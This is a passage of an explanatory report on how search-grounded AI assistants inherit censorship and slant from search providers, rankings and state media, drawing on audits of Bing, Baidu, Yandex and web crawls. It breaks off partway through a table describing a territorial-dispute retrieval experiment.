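# How AI search assistants inherit censorship and slant from local sources

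## How an assistant finds its sources, and where filtering can enter

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot that looks up web pages and writes its answer from what it finds. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all work this way for at least some questions. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 countries in which 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

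The assistant usually gets its pages from a search provider, which is a search engine or index. Its answer therefore depends on what that provider holds and returns for a given language and place. A government may have had the provider remove pages, or outlets under its control may fill the top results. This report uses "inheritance" to mean that the answer can then have the same gaps and slant, whatever the assistant's developer intended.

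An assistant's answer depends heavily on the pages it retrieves. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports. In one comparison, switching search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Over 70% of all errors came from retrieval, and a model that had found the right page almost always gave the right answer. This suggests that a model will reproduce a one-sided page about as reliably as a fair one.

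Censorship occurs when someone with power over publishing or distribution stops a page from appearing, has it taken down or keeps readers from finding it. Slant is a consistent lean in an answer's sources or wording. Even when every statement is true, an answer can be slanted because it gives one account far more room than the others. Censorship often produces slant as a by-product.

### What there is to find

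Suppose a fire has killed eleven miners at Akdere, a fictional coal town in Turkey. A user in Ankara asks an assistant in Turkish, "Akdere'deki maden yangını önlenebilir miydi?" A user in London asks the same question in English, "Could the Akdere mine fire have been prevented?"

Ten Turkish news sites sent reporters. Four are state-controlled, meaning that a government sets their editorial line, and they carried the ministry's explanation that the cause was an unforeseeable release of gas. The other six learned that an inspector had warned about the ventilation a year earlier. An outlet can receive public money without being state-controlled. The BBC does, and Suzgun and colleagues chose its regional services partly for their editorial independence. A private newspaper whose owner relies on government contracts is harder to classify, so any count of state-controlled sources depends on the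 definition used.

Some of the six reports can be lost before anyone asks a question. One editor drops the story after a call from a prosecutor, so there is no page for a search engine to return. A court orders the search provider to delist two more reports. Delisting means removing a page or a whole site from search results, either everywhere or in one country. Here the order covers only Turkey, and the pages themselves stay online. A fourth outlet blocks AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for an index, because it objects to the companies using its work for free. This isn't censorship, but it harms the answer in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a site is eligible for inclusion only if it allows the company's crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and its host lets the crawler's traffic through.

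From Turkey, the assistant can now reach four state-controlled reports and two others. The ministry's side makes up 67% of the coverage it can reach, up from 40%, even though that side has published nothing new. The assistant can still reach four independent Turkish reports from London, where the court order doesn't apply.

Commercial agreements also affect which sources an assistant can use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the feature launched in 2024 using outside search providers and material that partner publishers supplied directly. The named partners were all North American or western European, including the Associated Press, Le Monde and News Corp. Suzgun and colleagues warn that, in their test, a chatbot would have had a built-in advantage if its developer had a more permissive crawling agreement with the BBC. A provincial Turkish newspaper probably has no such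 agreement with any AI developer.

The London user has a different problem. Few English-language newsrooms cover a Turkish coal town, so for the first day or two the question may fall into a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that poor ones fill the results. Such a void can form without censorship, simply because too few people write about the topic in that language. The results may consist of two agency dispatches, some sites that reword them, and the English edition of one of the four state-controlled outlets.

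### From the question to the query

Assistants search the web for only some questions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, whether the model searches depends on the prompt, unless the developer requires a search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* states that Claude searches for recent events, current figures and matters that may have changed, and answers directly where it can draw on established facts. A question about last week's fire would trigger a search, but one about a fire in 1992 might not, and any slant in the answer would then come from what the model learned in training.

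Next the model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to one search provider and then, after reading the results, send a narrower query about one compound to another. Saved memories can also change the wording of queries. Anthropic says that finding a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison usually takes ten or more.

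Rewriting the user's question as a search query can slant the results before the search begins. For the user in Ankara, the model might write a query with *kaza*, "accident", or one with *ihmal*, "negligence". The ministry uses *kaza*, so a query with that word will tend to match the ministry's pages. The model might also write the query in English, which would make the two remaining independent reports, both in Turkish, much harder to match.

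That second possibility is difficult to check from outside. OpenAI gives developers no rule for the language of the queries, and neither its search tool nor Anthropic's has a language field in its definition, so the language of a search would depend largely on the words the model writes. This is some cause for concern, because Suzgun and colleagues found that models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Citations alone cannot show whether the queries, the ranking or the model's choice of pages caused this.

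### The provider and the market setting

The query then goes to the search provider, often with a market setting, a combination of country and language that changes which pages come back and in what order. Microsoft's version is the most explicit. *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, its guide to connecting an assistant to Bing, gives the setting as a language followed by a country, so the Ankara search would carry "tr-TR" and the London search "en-GB". If a developer requests a market that Bing does not list, Bing substitutes the nearest fit from an internal mapping that can change. A separate setting, "set_lang", controls only the language of buttons and other interface text, so a developer who sets it to Turkish but leaves out the market has not requested Turkish results.

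Other companies ask for a location but not a language. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept an approximate location made up of country, region, city and time zone. In Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, the developer supplies latitude and longitude. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI estimates the user's location from their internet address and may share it in general form with search providers, so a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make the user appear to be searching from another country. According to a second OpenAI guide, *Web search*, the company's newer Agents API sends no location to the search if the developer leaves the field empty.

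A user's search language and location can therefore vary independently. Kerche and colleagues compared four kinds of user: the local, who searches from the country in its own language; the tourist, who searches from there in English; the diaspora user, who searches from abroad in the country's language; and the foreigner, who searches from abroad in English. They found that both language and location affected the sources returned. In the Akdere case, the Ankara user is a local and the London user is a foreigner. Someone searching in Turkish from London would be the best placed of the four, because they would avoid the court's delisting and their search terms would match the Turkish reports. Someone searching in English from Ankara would face both the delisting and the thin English coverage.

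A search tool may not offer every country as a setting. Brave, which runs its own search engine, accepts country and search language as separate values, as the sample request in skills.sh's *Web search* shows. Brave Search Python Client's *CLI Reference*, the manual for a third-party tool, lists China, Russia and Turkey as countries but not Ukraine, Belarus or Iran. It also lists Ukrainian as a language. If its country list matches Brave's own, a developer can request pages in Ukrainian but not results as seen from Ukraine. The tool defaults to all regions.

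The search provider matters because a page delisted by one search engine may still appear in another. Microsoft's tools use Bing and Google's use Google Search, although developers can also connect Gemini to an outside provider, as Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* explains. The evidence for Claude's provider is less direct. In the blog post *Anthropic Trust Center*, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its users' data. When he asked Claude to search for pelican facts, the ten pages it cited exactly matched Brave's results for the same query. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub-processors*, a summary of the list, names Brave Search among the companies that process data for users of any Anthropic product.

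ChatGPT is the most complicated case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a recipient of queries and approximate location, except in healthcare workspaces, which do not use Bing. *ChatGPT search result providers*, a September 2026 study by the analytics vendor Peec, reports that ChatGPT combines OpenAI's own index with at least eight outside sources, some of which copy results from Google. This is one vendor's interpretation of ChatGPT's server traffic, and OpenAI's guide for developers names no provider. If Peec is right, a page that Google has delisted in Turkey could disappear from some of the results ChatGPT draws on, even if OpenAI never received a court order.

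Perplexity searches its own index. Developers can filter searches by country, language and site, according to Strands Agents, an outside toolkit. They can either allow or exclude up to 20 sites, according to TanStack, another outside toolkit.

| Developer | Location | Language | Choice of sites | Known provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Country, region, city, time zone | No field in the search tool | Up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked | Own index; Bing for Enterprise and Edu; others reported |
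| Anthropic | Country, region, city, time zone | No field in the search tool | Allowed or blocked, never both | Brave Search |
| Google Cloud | Latitude and longitude | None shown in the main guide | Sites to exclude | Google Search; Exa as an option |
| Microsoft | Part of the market setting | Part of the market setting | Only in the Custom Search version | Bing |
| Perplexity | Country | Language filter | Up to 20 allowed or excluded | Own index |
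| Brave | Country | Search language | Custom re-ranking and filters | Own search engine |

### Ranking and the choice among results

The provider returns a ranked list, which can be short. Microsoft returns five results by default and at most 50. Six reports on the fire are accessible from Turkey. If the ranking favours large, much-visited sites, the four state-controlled outlets take the first four places and one independent report comes fifth. With the default setting, the model doesn't receive the sixth report, even though nobody has censored it. A setting of ten would have included it.

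Companies disclose little about how providers and assistants rank pages. OpenAI says only that it uses "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, and it does not guarantee that any site will appear. Kerche and colleagues complain that AI companies give little information about how their systems search, which sources they retrieve and how they select among them. They argue that a skewed set of sources can come from the model's calls to the search tool, the search infrastructure, the ranking, the model's own selection, or some interaction between these.

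The assistant's selection from the search results is also a filter. Microsoft warns developers that the model may not use everything Bing returns. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it, so they read some results in full but may take little more than a title from others. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a short program that discards results it judges irrelevant before they reach the model's working text. This saves money on long searches, but a crude test of relevance, such as whether a result contains the word "ministry", could discard the inspector's warning unread.

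Developers can add their own filters. Besides the lists of allowed and blocked sites, Brave's *Service APIs* describes "Goggles", sets of rules that move chosen sites up or down the results. An organisation's administrator can restrict which sites Claude searches for all its members. These controls work the same way whatever a site's politics, so a developer can use the same kind of list to block the four state-controlled outlets or the two independent ones.

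### The answer and its citations

Suppose the model in Ankara reads three of its five results, two of them from state-controlled outlets. It accurately reports that the ministry attributes the fire to a sudden release of gas, that rescue teams arrived within the hour, and that one newspaper alleges an earlier warning. The London answer, drawn from an agency dispatch and a Turkish report that the court order did not cover, begins with the inspector.

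The user in Ankara may notice the slant, because users can check the citations. Anyone who knows the Turkish press will recognise two of the three names and give them less weight. Developers can often see more than users can. OpenAI gives them the complete list of pages consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, and Google Cloud links individual passages of the answer to their source pages. Microsoft withholds the raw results from both developers and users but supplies the citations and a link to the Bing query.

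The delisted reports are much harder to notice. Anthropic's tool returns an address, a title, the date of the last update and the encrypted text for each page it finds, but nothing for a page that the provider left out. Microsoft's link to the Bing query would not help much either, since a user who opens it in Ankara is likely to get results for the Turkish market again, with the same reports missing. To suspect a gap, the user has to already know that the reports exist or see what the same question returns in London.

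Even that comparison would not identify the cause. The Ankara answer leaves out reports for several different reasons. One editor gave in to the prosecutor, the court had delisted two outlets, another outlet blocked the crawler, and another ranked sixth when the list had room for only five. These omissions all look the same in the finished answer.

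## What audits of localized search engines have found

Researchers who test a search engine directly can send it any query, thousands of times and from several places, which lets them tell apart some causes that look the same in an assistant's answer. They have mostly tested search engines used in China and Russia, nearly always through the engines' public websites. Their findings apply to an assistant only if it uses the same search provider under the same conditions.

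### Telling a removed page from one that never existed

The simplest method is to send the same query from two places and compare the results. An independent researcher, Xia Chu, sent more than 30,000 search terms to Microsoft's Bing from inside and outside China. *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*, published in March 2014 by GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, reports the results. Xia found that Bing showed users in China nothing for 139 terms and withheld 329 entire websites and 1,593 individual pages from them. One of the sites was the blog of He Weifang, a pro-democracy legal scholar at Peking University. The Chinese company that hosted the blog had left it up, and Baidu, Bing's main competitor in China, still listed it.

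Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Results change from hour to hour, and search engines vary them at random to test new rankings. Auditors therefore use automated browsers that start with no cookies or history and send their queries at the same moment. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about Israel and Palestine, found that browsing history changed results on Google and DuckDuckGo, although both companies say they do not personalize in this way. Auditors make a browser appear local by connecting it through a VPN or proxy, but the server may not be where the seller claims. Search engines also block traffic that looks automated. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit carried out before elections in the EU and the United States, some of the five bots at each location failed to collect results in some runs.

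Even a careful comparison shows only that two sets of results differ. The cause could be censorship or a ranking formula that favours local sites. Herdict, a blog on internet censorship, complained in *Bing Needs to Explain Its Search Algorithms* (2014) that companies' secret algorithms were making these two causes harder to tell apart.

*Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a way to tell whether a search returns nothing because of a filter or because no pages match. The researchers use "truisms", queries that are certain to return results unless a filter blocks them. On Bing, they joined the suspect text to "microsoft" with the symbol for "or". Many pages contain "microsoft", so an empty result means that the suspect text triggered a filter. On Baidu, they searched for pages on Chinese commercial sites that did not contain the suspect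 text. This worked because Baidu's filter reacts to a forbidden word even when the user asks to exclude it.

A program then finds which words triggered the filter by cutting away half the text and testing again. If the filter still reacts, the program cuts further; if not, it restores some of the text and makes a smaller cut. It continues until it has the exact characters, then repeats the test twice over the following hours. Knowing the exact characters helps to avoid wrong guesses about motive. In 2022 a journalist noticed that the Chinese microblogging site Weibo was restricting searches for "potato", shortly after a public argument between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname is "little potato". Weibo did restrict the nickname, but it restricted the English word because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana.

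A third test checks which sites can appear in the results. The researchers repeat the truism query but restrict results to microsoft.com, a foreign site that is reachable in China and unlikely to have official approval. If the unrestricted query returns pages and the restricted one returns none, the search engine is limiting results for that text to approved sites. Repeating the test with other sites shows which ones are approved.

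### Total and partial censorship in China

Citizen Lab used these methods on eight platforms accessible in China. The web search engines were Baidu, Sogou and Bing, and the others were Weibo, the video services Douyin and Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong. Bing was the only one of the eight run by a non-Chinese company. The researchers distinguished "hard" censorship, in which a query returns nothing, from "soft" censorship, in which it returns only results from approved sources. On the web search engines, those sources were mostly Chinese government sites and state-owned or state-approved media.

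The first experiment tested the names of 18,863 people with popular Wikipedia articles. At least one platform censored 1,054 of them, or about one in 18. Nearly all of the censorship by web search engines was soft. Baidu and Sogou returned no results for the same two people, Xi Jinping's daughter and a mixed martial artist critical of the government, and Bing hard-censored no names.

The second experiment used 505,903 keywords that researchers had previously found on other Chinese censorship lists and uncovered 60,774 different rules, each a word or combination of words that triggers a filter. That total excludes Douyin's rules because Douyin blocked the testing before the researchers could finish. The third experiment fed in text from news articles as they appeared and showed how quickly companies add rules. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in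 March 2023, and by early April Baidu was returning nothing for queries that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping".

| Search engine | Names censored, of 18,863 | Approved sites found for a soft-censored query | Who is affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu | 219 | Roughly 70 or 301, depending on the query | All users |
| Bing | 189 | 92 | Users in mainland China |
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67, depending on the query | All users |

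The site counts come from a test of 326 sites, so the full lists may be longer. The last column comes from Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China*, a set of questions and answers about the study.

Bing had fewer rules than Baidu, but its political rules were broader. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname. Many targeted insults or puns on his name. Bing had one, which covered every query containing the character. It accidentally caught searches for the actress Xi Xue. Taken literally, the rule would also cover everyday words such as 学习, "to study", and 习惯, "habit", although Bing's filter sometimes took account of neighbouring characters.

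Citizen Lab compared the breadth of the platforms' censorship rules by counting how many web pages contained the words in each rule. By this measure, Baidu censored slightly more than Bing overall, mainly because it restricted more searches about sex, illegal goods and crime, but Bing censored more on politics and religion. The measure is rough because it counts pages rather than people's searches, and the researchers sorted only a sample of 200 rules per platform by topic. Still, the results give no reason to think that an assistant searching from China would get a freer view of Chinese politics by using an American company's search engine.

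Soft censorship is the more serious problem for an assistant. If a search returns nothing, the assistant can tell the user or try other words. But if someone in Shanghai searches Bing for Han Zheng, a senior Chinese politician whose name all three search engines soft-censored, the results page looks full and normal. A reader who knows the Chinese press might notice that every site on it is official or officially approved. An assistant would condense this page into a paragraph with perhaps three citations, all to what look like ordinary news sites. The assistant would have no failed search to report, and the user would see too few sources to notice a pattern.

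Citizen Lab suggests that search companies prefer soft censorship because it is less obvious and because users who get no results may try a competitor. Broken links can also make users suspicious. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes an older comparison by Jiang, based on 3,160 search results, in which Google returned 400 links that users in China could not open and Baidu returned 171. Baidu's users therefore had less reason to suspect that anything was missing, and an assistant that tried to open the pages would also find fewer signs of it.

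Outside pressure has changed Bing's filtering only a little. Xia's 329 hidden websites included the entire Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. When GreatFire raised this with Microsoft, the company replied that its policy was to remove results as narrowly as Chinese law allowed, and it restored all five. The other 324 sites were still hidden when GreatFire published its report. Ten years later, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024) reported that Microsoft's list of restricted subjects had grown.

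### When filtering crosses a border

In February 2014 GreatFire searched Bing and Google from the United States for terms that the Chinese government considers sensitive. It concluded that Bing was filtering results worldwide, especially for searches in Chinese.

AFP's *Microsoft denies Chinese-language Bing search censorship* (2014) describes a journalists' check of Bing results from outside China for Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who was then in prison. In Chinese, six of the top ten results were government or state media pages carrying the same long attack on him. In English, Bing returned pages from the Norwegian Nobel Committee, the New York Times and Wikipedia. Google's first page of results in Chinese included Wikipedia and the BBC, so the query's language alone cannot explain Bing's results.

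Microsoft denied any censorship. In a statement quoted in GreatFire's *No error here*, the company said that a fault had displayed a removal notice on some searches, but that the results "are and were unaltered outside of China". It said FreeWeibo, a GreatFire site that republishes deleted Chinese posts, was missing because Bing had at some point marked the homepage as low-quality or adult content, and that the page had been made eligible again after a review. GreatFire rejected both explanations and pointed out that FreeWeibo was missing even with the adult-content filter off.

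The evidence from 2014 does not settle the dispute. Quartz's *Is Microsoft’s Bing spreading the Chinese government’s censorship around the world?* found GreatFire's results mixed and its criteria for "heavily censored" unclear. Bing had not censored the Chinese phrase for the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A political filter would be expected to block this phrase, so a ranking formula that favoured mainland sites may explain at least part of what GreatFire saw. Nobody tested this explanation with a truism. Whatever the cause, an assistant searching in Chinese would have received six copies of the same attack on Liu.

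A clearer failure came in 2021, when Bing stopped showing users in the United States and Europe photographs of "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, shortly before the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Microsoft blamed "accidental human error", according to Bloomberg Law.

The best statistical evidence of filtering across borders comes from autosuggestions, the completions a search box offers as someone types. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) tested more than 100,000 names on Bing in December 2021. It counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though people in the region being tested had searched for it at least 35 times in six months. With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters were censored. Of these, 30 belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, compared with 11 of the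 120 names in a random sample of uncensored names. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 3 in 100 quintillion.

The evidence for names in Latin letters was less straightforward. Bing censored 641 of them, mostly the names of people connected with pornography. Some others seem to have been censored because they contain the name "Dick". Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, a share that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then looked only at Chinese names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. All eight censored names were political, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

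According to International Business Times, Microsoft said that a technical error had kept some valid suggestions from a small number of users, and that it had already fixed the problem. In a statement quoted by Vice, it also said that a missing suggestion has not necessarily been blocked. Citizen Lab received Microsoft's reply on May 17, 2022, and ran another test the next day, using all 366 dates written out in English. With the United States setting, Bing suggested every date except "june fourth".

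The study shows that restrictions meant for one market can affect another, although autosuggestions themselves matter little to an assistant, because the model writes its own queries. Citizen Lab thought it plausible that this was an accident, since the list of censored names kept changing. The gaps also spread to other products. DuckDuckGo, which uses Bing's data, offered no suggestions after "xi" and a space. The search box in the Windows Start menu, when set to the United States, offered none for "xi j". An assistant's developer could therefore choose a provider other than Bing and still receive some of Bing's omissions.

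Later evidence suggests that Bing's political filtering of actual search results affects only users in mainland China. Citizen Lab reported this in 2023 and was confident enough in the finding to use Bing's Canadian version as its uncensored baseline when it counted the pages affected by each rule.

### Yandex and the Russian court order

Research on Yandex, Russia's largest home-grown search engine, relies on comparisons with Google. The fullest audit, *Gauging reference and source bias over time*, covers the anti-corruption protests of March 26, 2017. Kravets and Toepfl (2021) collected 30,471 results for nine search terms from the two companies' web and news searches over the following twenty months. They measured how many results mentioned the protests and how many came from sites that regularly published criticism of Russia's leadership. Yandex scored lower than Google on both measures.

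In the first week, when the information was most useful to potential protesters, the share of web results mentioning the protests was on average 23 percentage points lower on Yandex than on Google. Over the rest of the period, it averaged 7 points lower. An assistant is most likely to search the web for recent events, so one that uses Yandex would rely on it most when the gap is widest.

A comparison like this cannot show whether Yandex removed pages or merely ranked them lower. Researchers had a better opportunity in 2021, when a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex, two weeks before Russia's parliamentary elections, to stop showing results for "Smart Voting", the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's scheme for uniting votes against the ruling party. Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022), in *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, searched for the phrase on both engines up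 to four times a day from September 10 to 20, through a VPN in Saint Petersburg, and collected 731 links.

Neither company did exactly what the court had ordered. Yandex said publicly that the order's requirements were unclear. Google kept returning the Smart Voting website, which the government had already blocked. On September 11, for example, 22% of Google's links went to sites affiliated with the scheme. Yandex linked to Navalny's team only once in the entire period. Between 20% and 40% of Yandex's top links went to blogs, often anonymous and pro-Kremlin, and some of the news stories it ranked highly claimed that Smart Voting was a Pentagon project. About half of the links on each search engine were neutral. Of the rest, nearly all of Google's favoured Smart Voting, while more of Yandex's opposed it than supported it.

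This evidence comes from one phrase, searched from one city for eleven days. But the timing and the near-total disappearance of one set of sites point more strongly to deliberate removal than the 2017 figures do. It is also an example of partial censorship, in which the results page stayed full but pro-government material replaced what was missing.

Google's results were not neutral either, and the company removes pages at governments' request. Makhortykh and colleagues cite Google's transparency figures from 2021, which cover all its services. Google was complying with a growing share of Russian requests and about 40% of Turkish ones, but almost none of China's. Based on those figures, Google may or may not have complied with the court order against the two Akdere reports.

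### The EU's removal of RT and Sputnik

Democracies also have pages removed from search results. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, two state-controlled Russian outlets. The European Commission told search companies that the ban covered links to the outlets' websites. This is censorship in the same sense as the court order in the Akdere example. Whether the ban also applies to chatbots is a separate legal question.

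The EU's ban leaves a much smaller gap in what an assistant can find than China's soft censorship does. The EU names the banned outlets in a public law, which RT's French branch challenged unsuccessfully in court. Someone in Madrid who searches for news about sanctions won't find RT's article but can still find everyone else's, though they would have to rely on other outlets' accounts to learn what RT reported. Under China's soft censorship, certain words in a query remove every site that is not on a secret list of approved sites.

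Published audits of this delisting are hard to find. Researchers have instead measured a related restriction, the blocking of RT's website by internet providers. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) lists four German networks that started blocking on four different dates between April 9 and May 10, 2022. Search engines may have been just as inconsistent. A researcher could check by searching "site:rt.com" on each search engine from inside and outside the EU.

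An outlet's arguments stay in search results after the outlet is removed, since other sites repeat them. For the largest recent audit, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026, *SWARM*) sent 360 queries in nine languages to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo on January 29 and 30, 2024. The queries concerned twenty claims that recur in Russian state media, for example that sanctions mainly harm Europe. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages returned and judged that 18% supported the claim in question. The share was 36% in Russian, 21% in German, 20% in English, 15% in Ukrainian and 8% in Hindi.

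Most of these pages were on sites not listed as Russian propaganda outlets. News outlets supplied 60% of all the pages, and about a fifth of those supported the claim. One German-language page argued that the EU was blocking RT to silence a critical voice.

The researchers sent every query from the same six places, including Frankfurt, Warsaw and Mumbai, so the gap between Russian and English is unlikely to come from where the searches took place. The percentages probably overstate what an ordinary user would see, because just over half of the pages came from queries worded to match the propaganda. The coders agreed only moderately, and least on the English pages. Since the rates combine four search engines, they cannot show whether Yandex did worse than Google.

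### When the findings apply to an assistant

None of the audits described here tested Brave, the search engine that Claude appears to use, or Perplexity's own index. The Bing findings are relevant to Microsoft's tools and to the parts of ChatGPT that use Bing, but only when a search triggers the filter.

Bing's political filter in China depends mainly on location. Citizen Lab found it only for users in mainland China, but an assistant usually sends its searches from a company's servers, not from the user's phone. A person in Shanghai whose assistant searches from a data centre in Ireland might therefore get unfiltered results, even with the market set to China. Citizen Lab's 2022 study also found that Bing's website offered only the China region to anyone connecting from a mainland address, so a developer with servers there might request British results and not get them. Both predictions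 are based on tests of the public website, and Bing's tools for developers may behave differently.

Baidu and Sogou filter results for everyone, including users outside China. Citizen Lab detected their filtering rules from Toronto. An assistant that relied on either search engine would inherit its lists of approved sites, wherever the assistant's servers or users were.

The wording of the query also affects the results, because particular words trigger the Chinese rules. If a user in China asks an assistant about "the president's third term" and the model adds Xi's name to make the search more precise, Bing would restrict the results to approved sites, even though the user never typed the name. A query in English might avoid the rule, but it would also match fewer Chinese pages.

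When Citizen Lab tried to open the sites in its approved-list test from Toronto, 17.5% failed to load properly, in some cases because the site blocked foreign visitors. An assistant with servers outside China could therefore avoid Bing's filter but still be unable to read some of the Chinese pages it found.

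## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

Researchers test how retrieved documents affect a model's answer by choosing the documents themselves. They ask the same model the same question several times, change only the documents supplied with it, and check whether the answer changes. An audit of a search engine can't show this effect because it only records which pages the search returns.

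The largest experiment of this kind used articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, whether or not it controls what they publish. Its results matter most where these outlets produce a large share of the available text, and that share varies greatly between languages.

### How much state media there is to find

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. FineWeb is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a project that has regularly copied large parts of the web for years. The researchers took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that also rates how much control governments have over each outlet, and extracted every page from those outlets' sites. This gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages,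 or 58 million after removing repeats, which are common because Common Crawl often copies the same page more than once.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that share from state-controlled outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
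| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |
| English (mid-2025) | 0.2% | 93% |

The shares are highest in languages with few other web pages. A high share is not a warning in itself. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all of the state media is editorially independent. The Uyghur figure doesn't necessarily measure Chinese propaganda, because Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has long published in Uyghur, and State Media Monitor now rates its parent agency as state-controlled. Some other outlets have no rating, so the last column doesn't show that the rest is independent.

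The low figure for Russian may understate the slant, because it counts only state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, points out that most Russian-language web pages come from inside Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the official line. One example is the 2023 expansion of the country's ban on "LGBT propaganda". A private Russian website may therefore carry the same account as a state outlet, or leave the subject out. For this reason, the model's developers filtered their Russian training data by topic as well as by site.

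State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the share of those state media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

Most of the rise to 93% happened because independent state media outlets nearly disappeared from the crawl, not because propaganda increased sharply. Of every 10,000 English pages in the 2013 crawl, about 36 came from state media: 14 from controlled outlets and 22 from independent ones such as the BBC. By mid-2025, only 19 did: 18 from controlled outlets and one from an independent outlet. Controlled outlets were about twice as common in early 2017 as in 2025.

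Li and colleagues think the shift happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers. They infer this from page counts, which fell several-fold for independent outlets but changed far less for controlled ones. They did not check the sites' crawler settings, and they acknowledge that changes in what Common Crawl collects could also affect the trend. They date the shift to late 2024, although their own crawl-by-crawl figures show the controlled share rising from about 70% in late 2023 to 81% in early 2024. An earlier jump, in 2016, happened instead because controlled outlets' pages more than doubled while independent outlets' pages held steady.

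The results also depend on which year's ratings are used. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change relabeled 58% of the English pages from American state media. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is 11 points lower than with the 2025 ratings.

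A crawl can also omit pages that a search index includes, because a publisher can block Common Crawl's program and still admit Google's or Microsoft's. A BBC article missing from the 2025 crawl may therefore be easy for an assistant to find. The shares are percentages of all web pages, including shops and forums. State media's share of pages relevant to a border dispute would probably be higher, but the researchers did not calculate its share of news.

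### The territorial-dispute experiment

The researchers used an existing set of questions to test how state media affects answers. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list, such as whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They put each question in English and in the main language of every claimant, which required 49 languages. The set used in 2026 has 720 questions.

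Suppose a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, and Wikipedia lists Spain as the country in control. Three scores describe the result.

- Agreement with Wikipedia compares only the English answer with the list. Both are Spain, so the score is 100.
- Consistency compares every pair of answers. The Spanish and English answers match, but the Arabic one matches neither, so one pair in three agrees and the score is 33.
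- The language gap compares how often the model names Wikipedia's country in that country's own language (call this C) with how often it does so in the other claimants' languages (N). The gap is (C − N) / N, written as a percentage.

The gap is meaningful only across many territories. It can't be calculated for the Ceuta example alone, because that would require dividing by N, which is zero. In 2023 Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents. It named the country given by Wikipedia 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in other languages. Dividing the 13.7-point difference by 63.2 gives a gap of about 22%. A gap of 100% would mean that the model named the country twice as often in the country's own language.

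GPT-4's gap changed easily even without documents. It fell to about 10% when the researchers had the model begin its answers "As a UN peacekeeper", and rose to about 34% when it answered as a citizen of the country whose language the question was in.

In the 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues supplied state media articles with each question. Their retriever, the program that picks the documents, used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the retriever returned the articles whose lists were closest to the question's.

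They varied two things. Query-level retrieval draws only on outlets from the country associated with the question's language, and topic-level retrieval pools the outlets of all the claimants. The articles were either domestic, in the country's own language, or foreign-targeted, in English. For a question about Crimea in Russian, this gives four combinations:

| | Domestic articles | Foreign-targeted articles |
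| --- | --- | --- |
| Query-level | Russian outlets, in Russian | Russian outlets, in English |
| Topic-level | Russian and Ukrainian outlets, in their own languages | Russian and Ukrainian outlets, in English |

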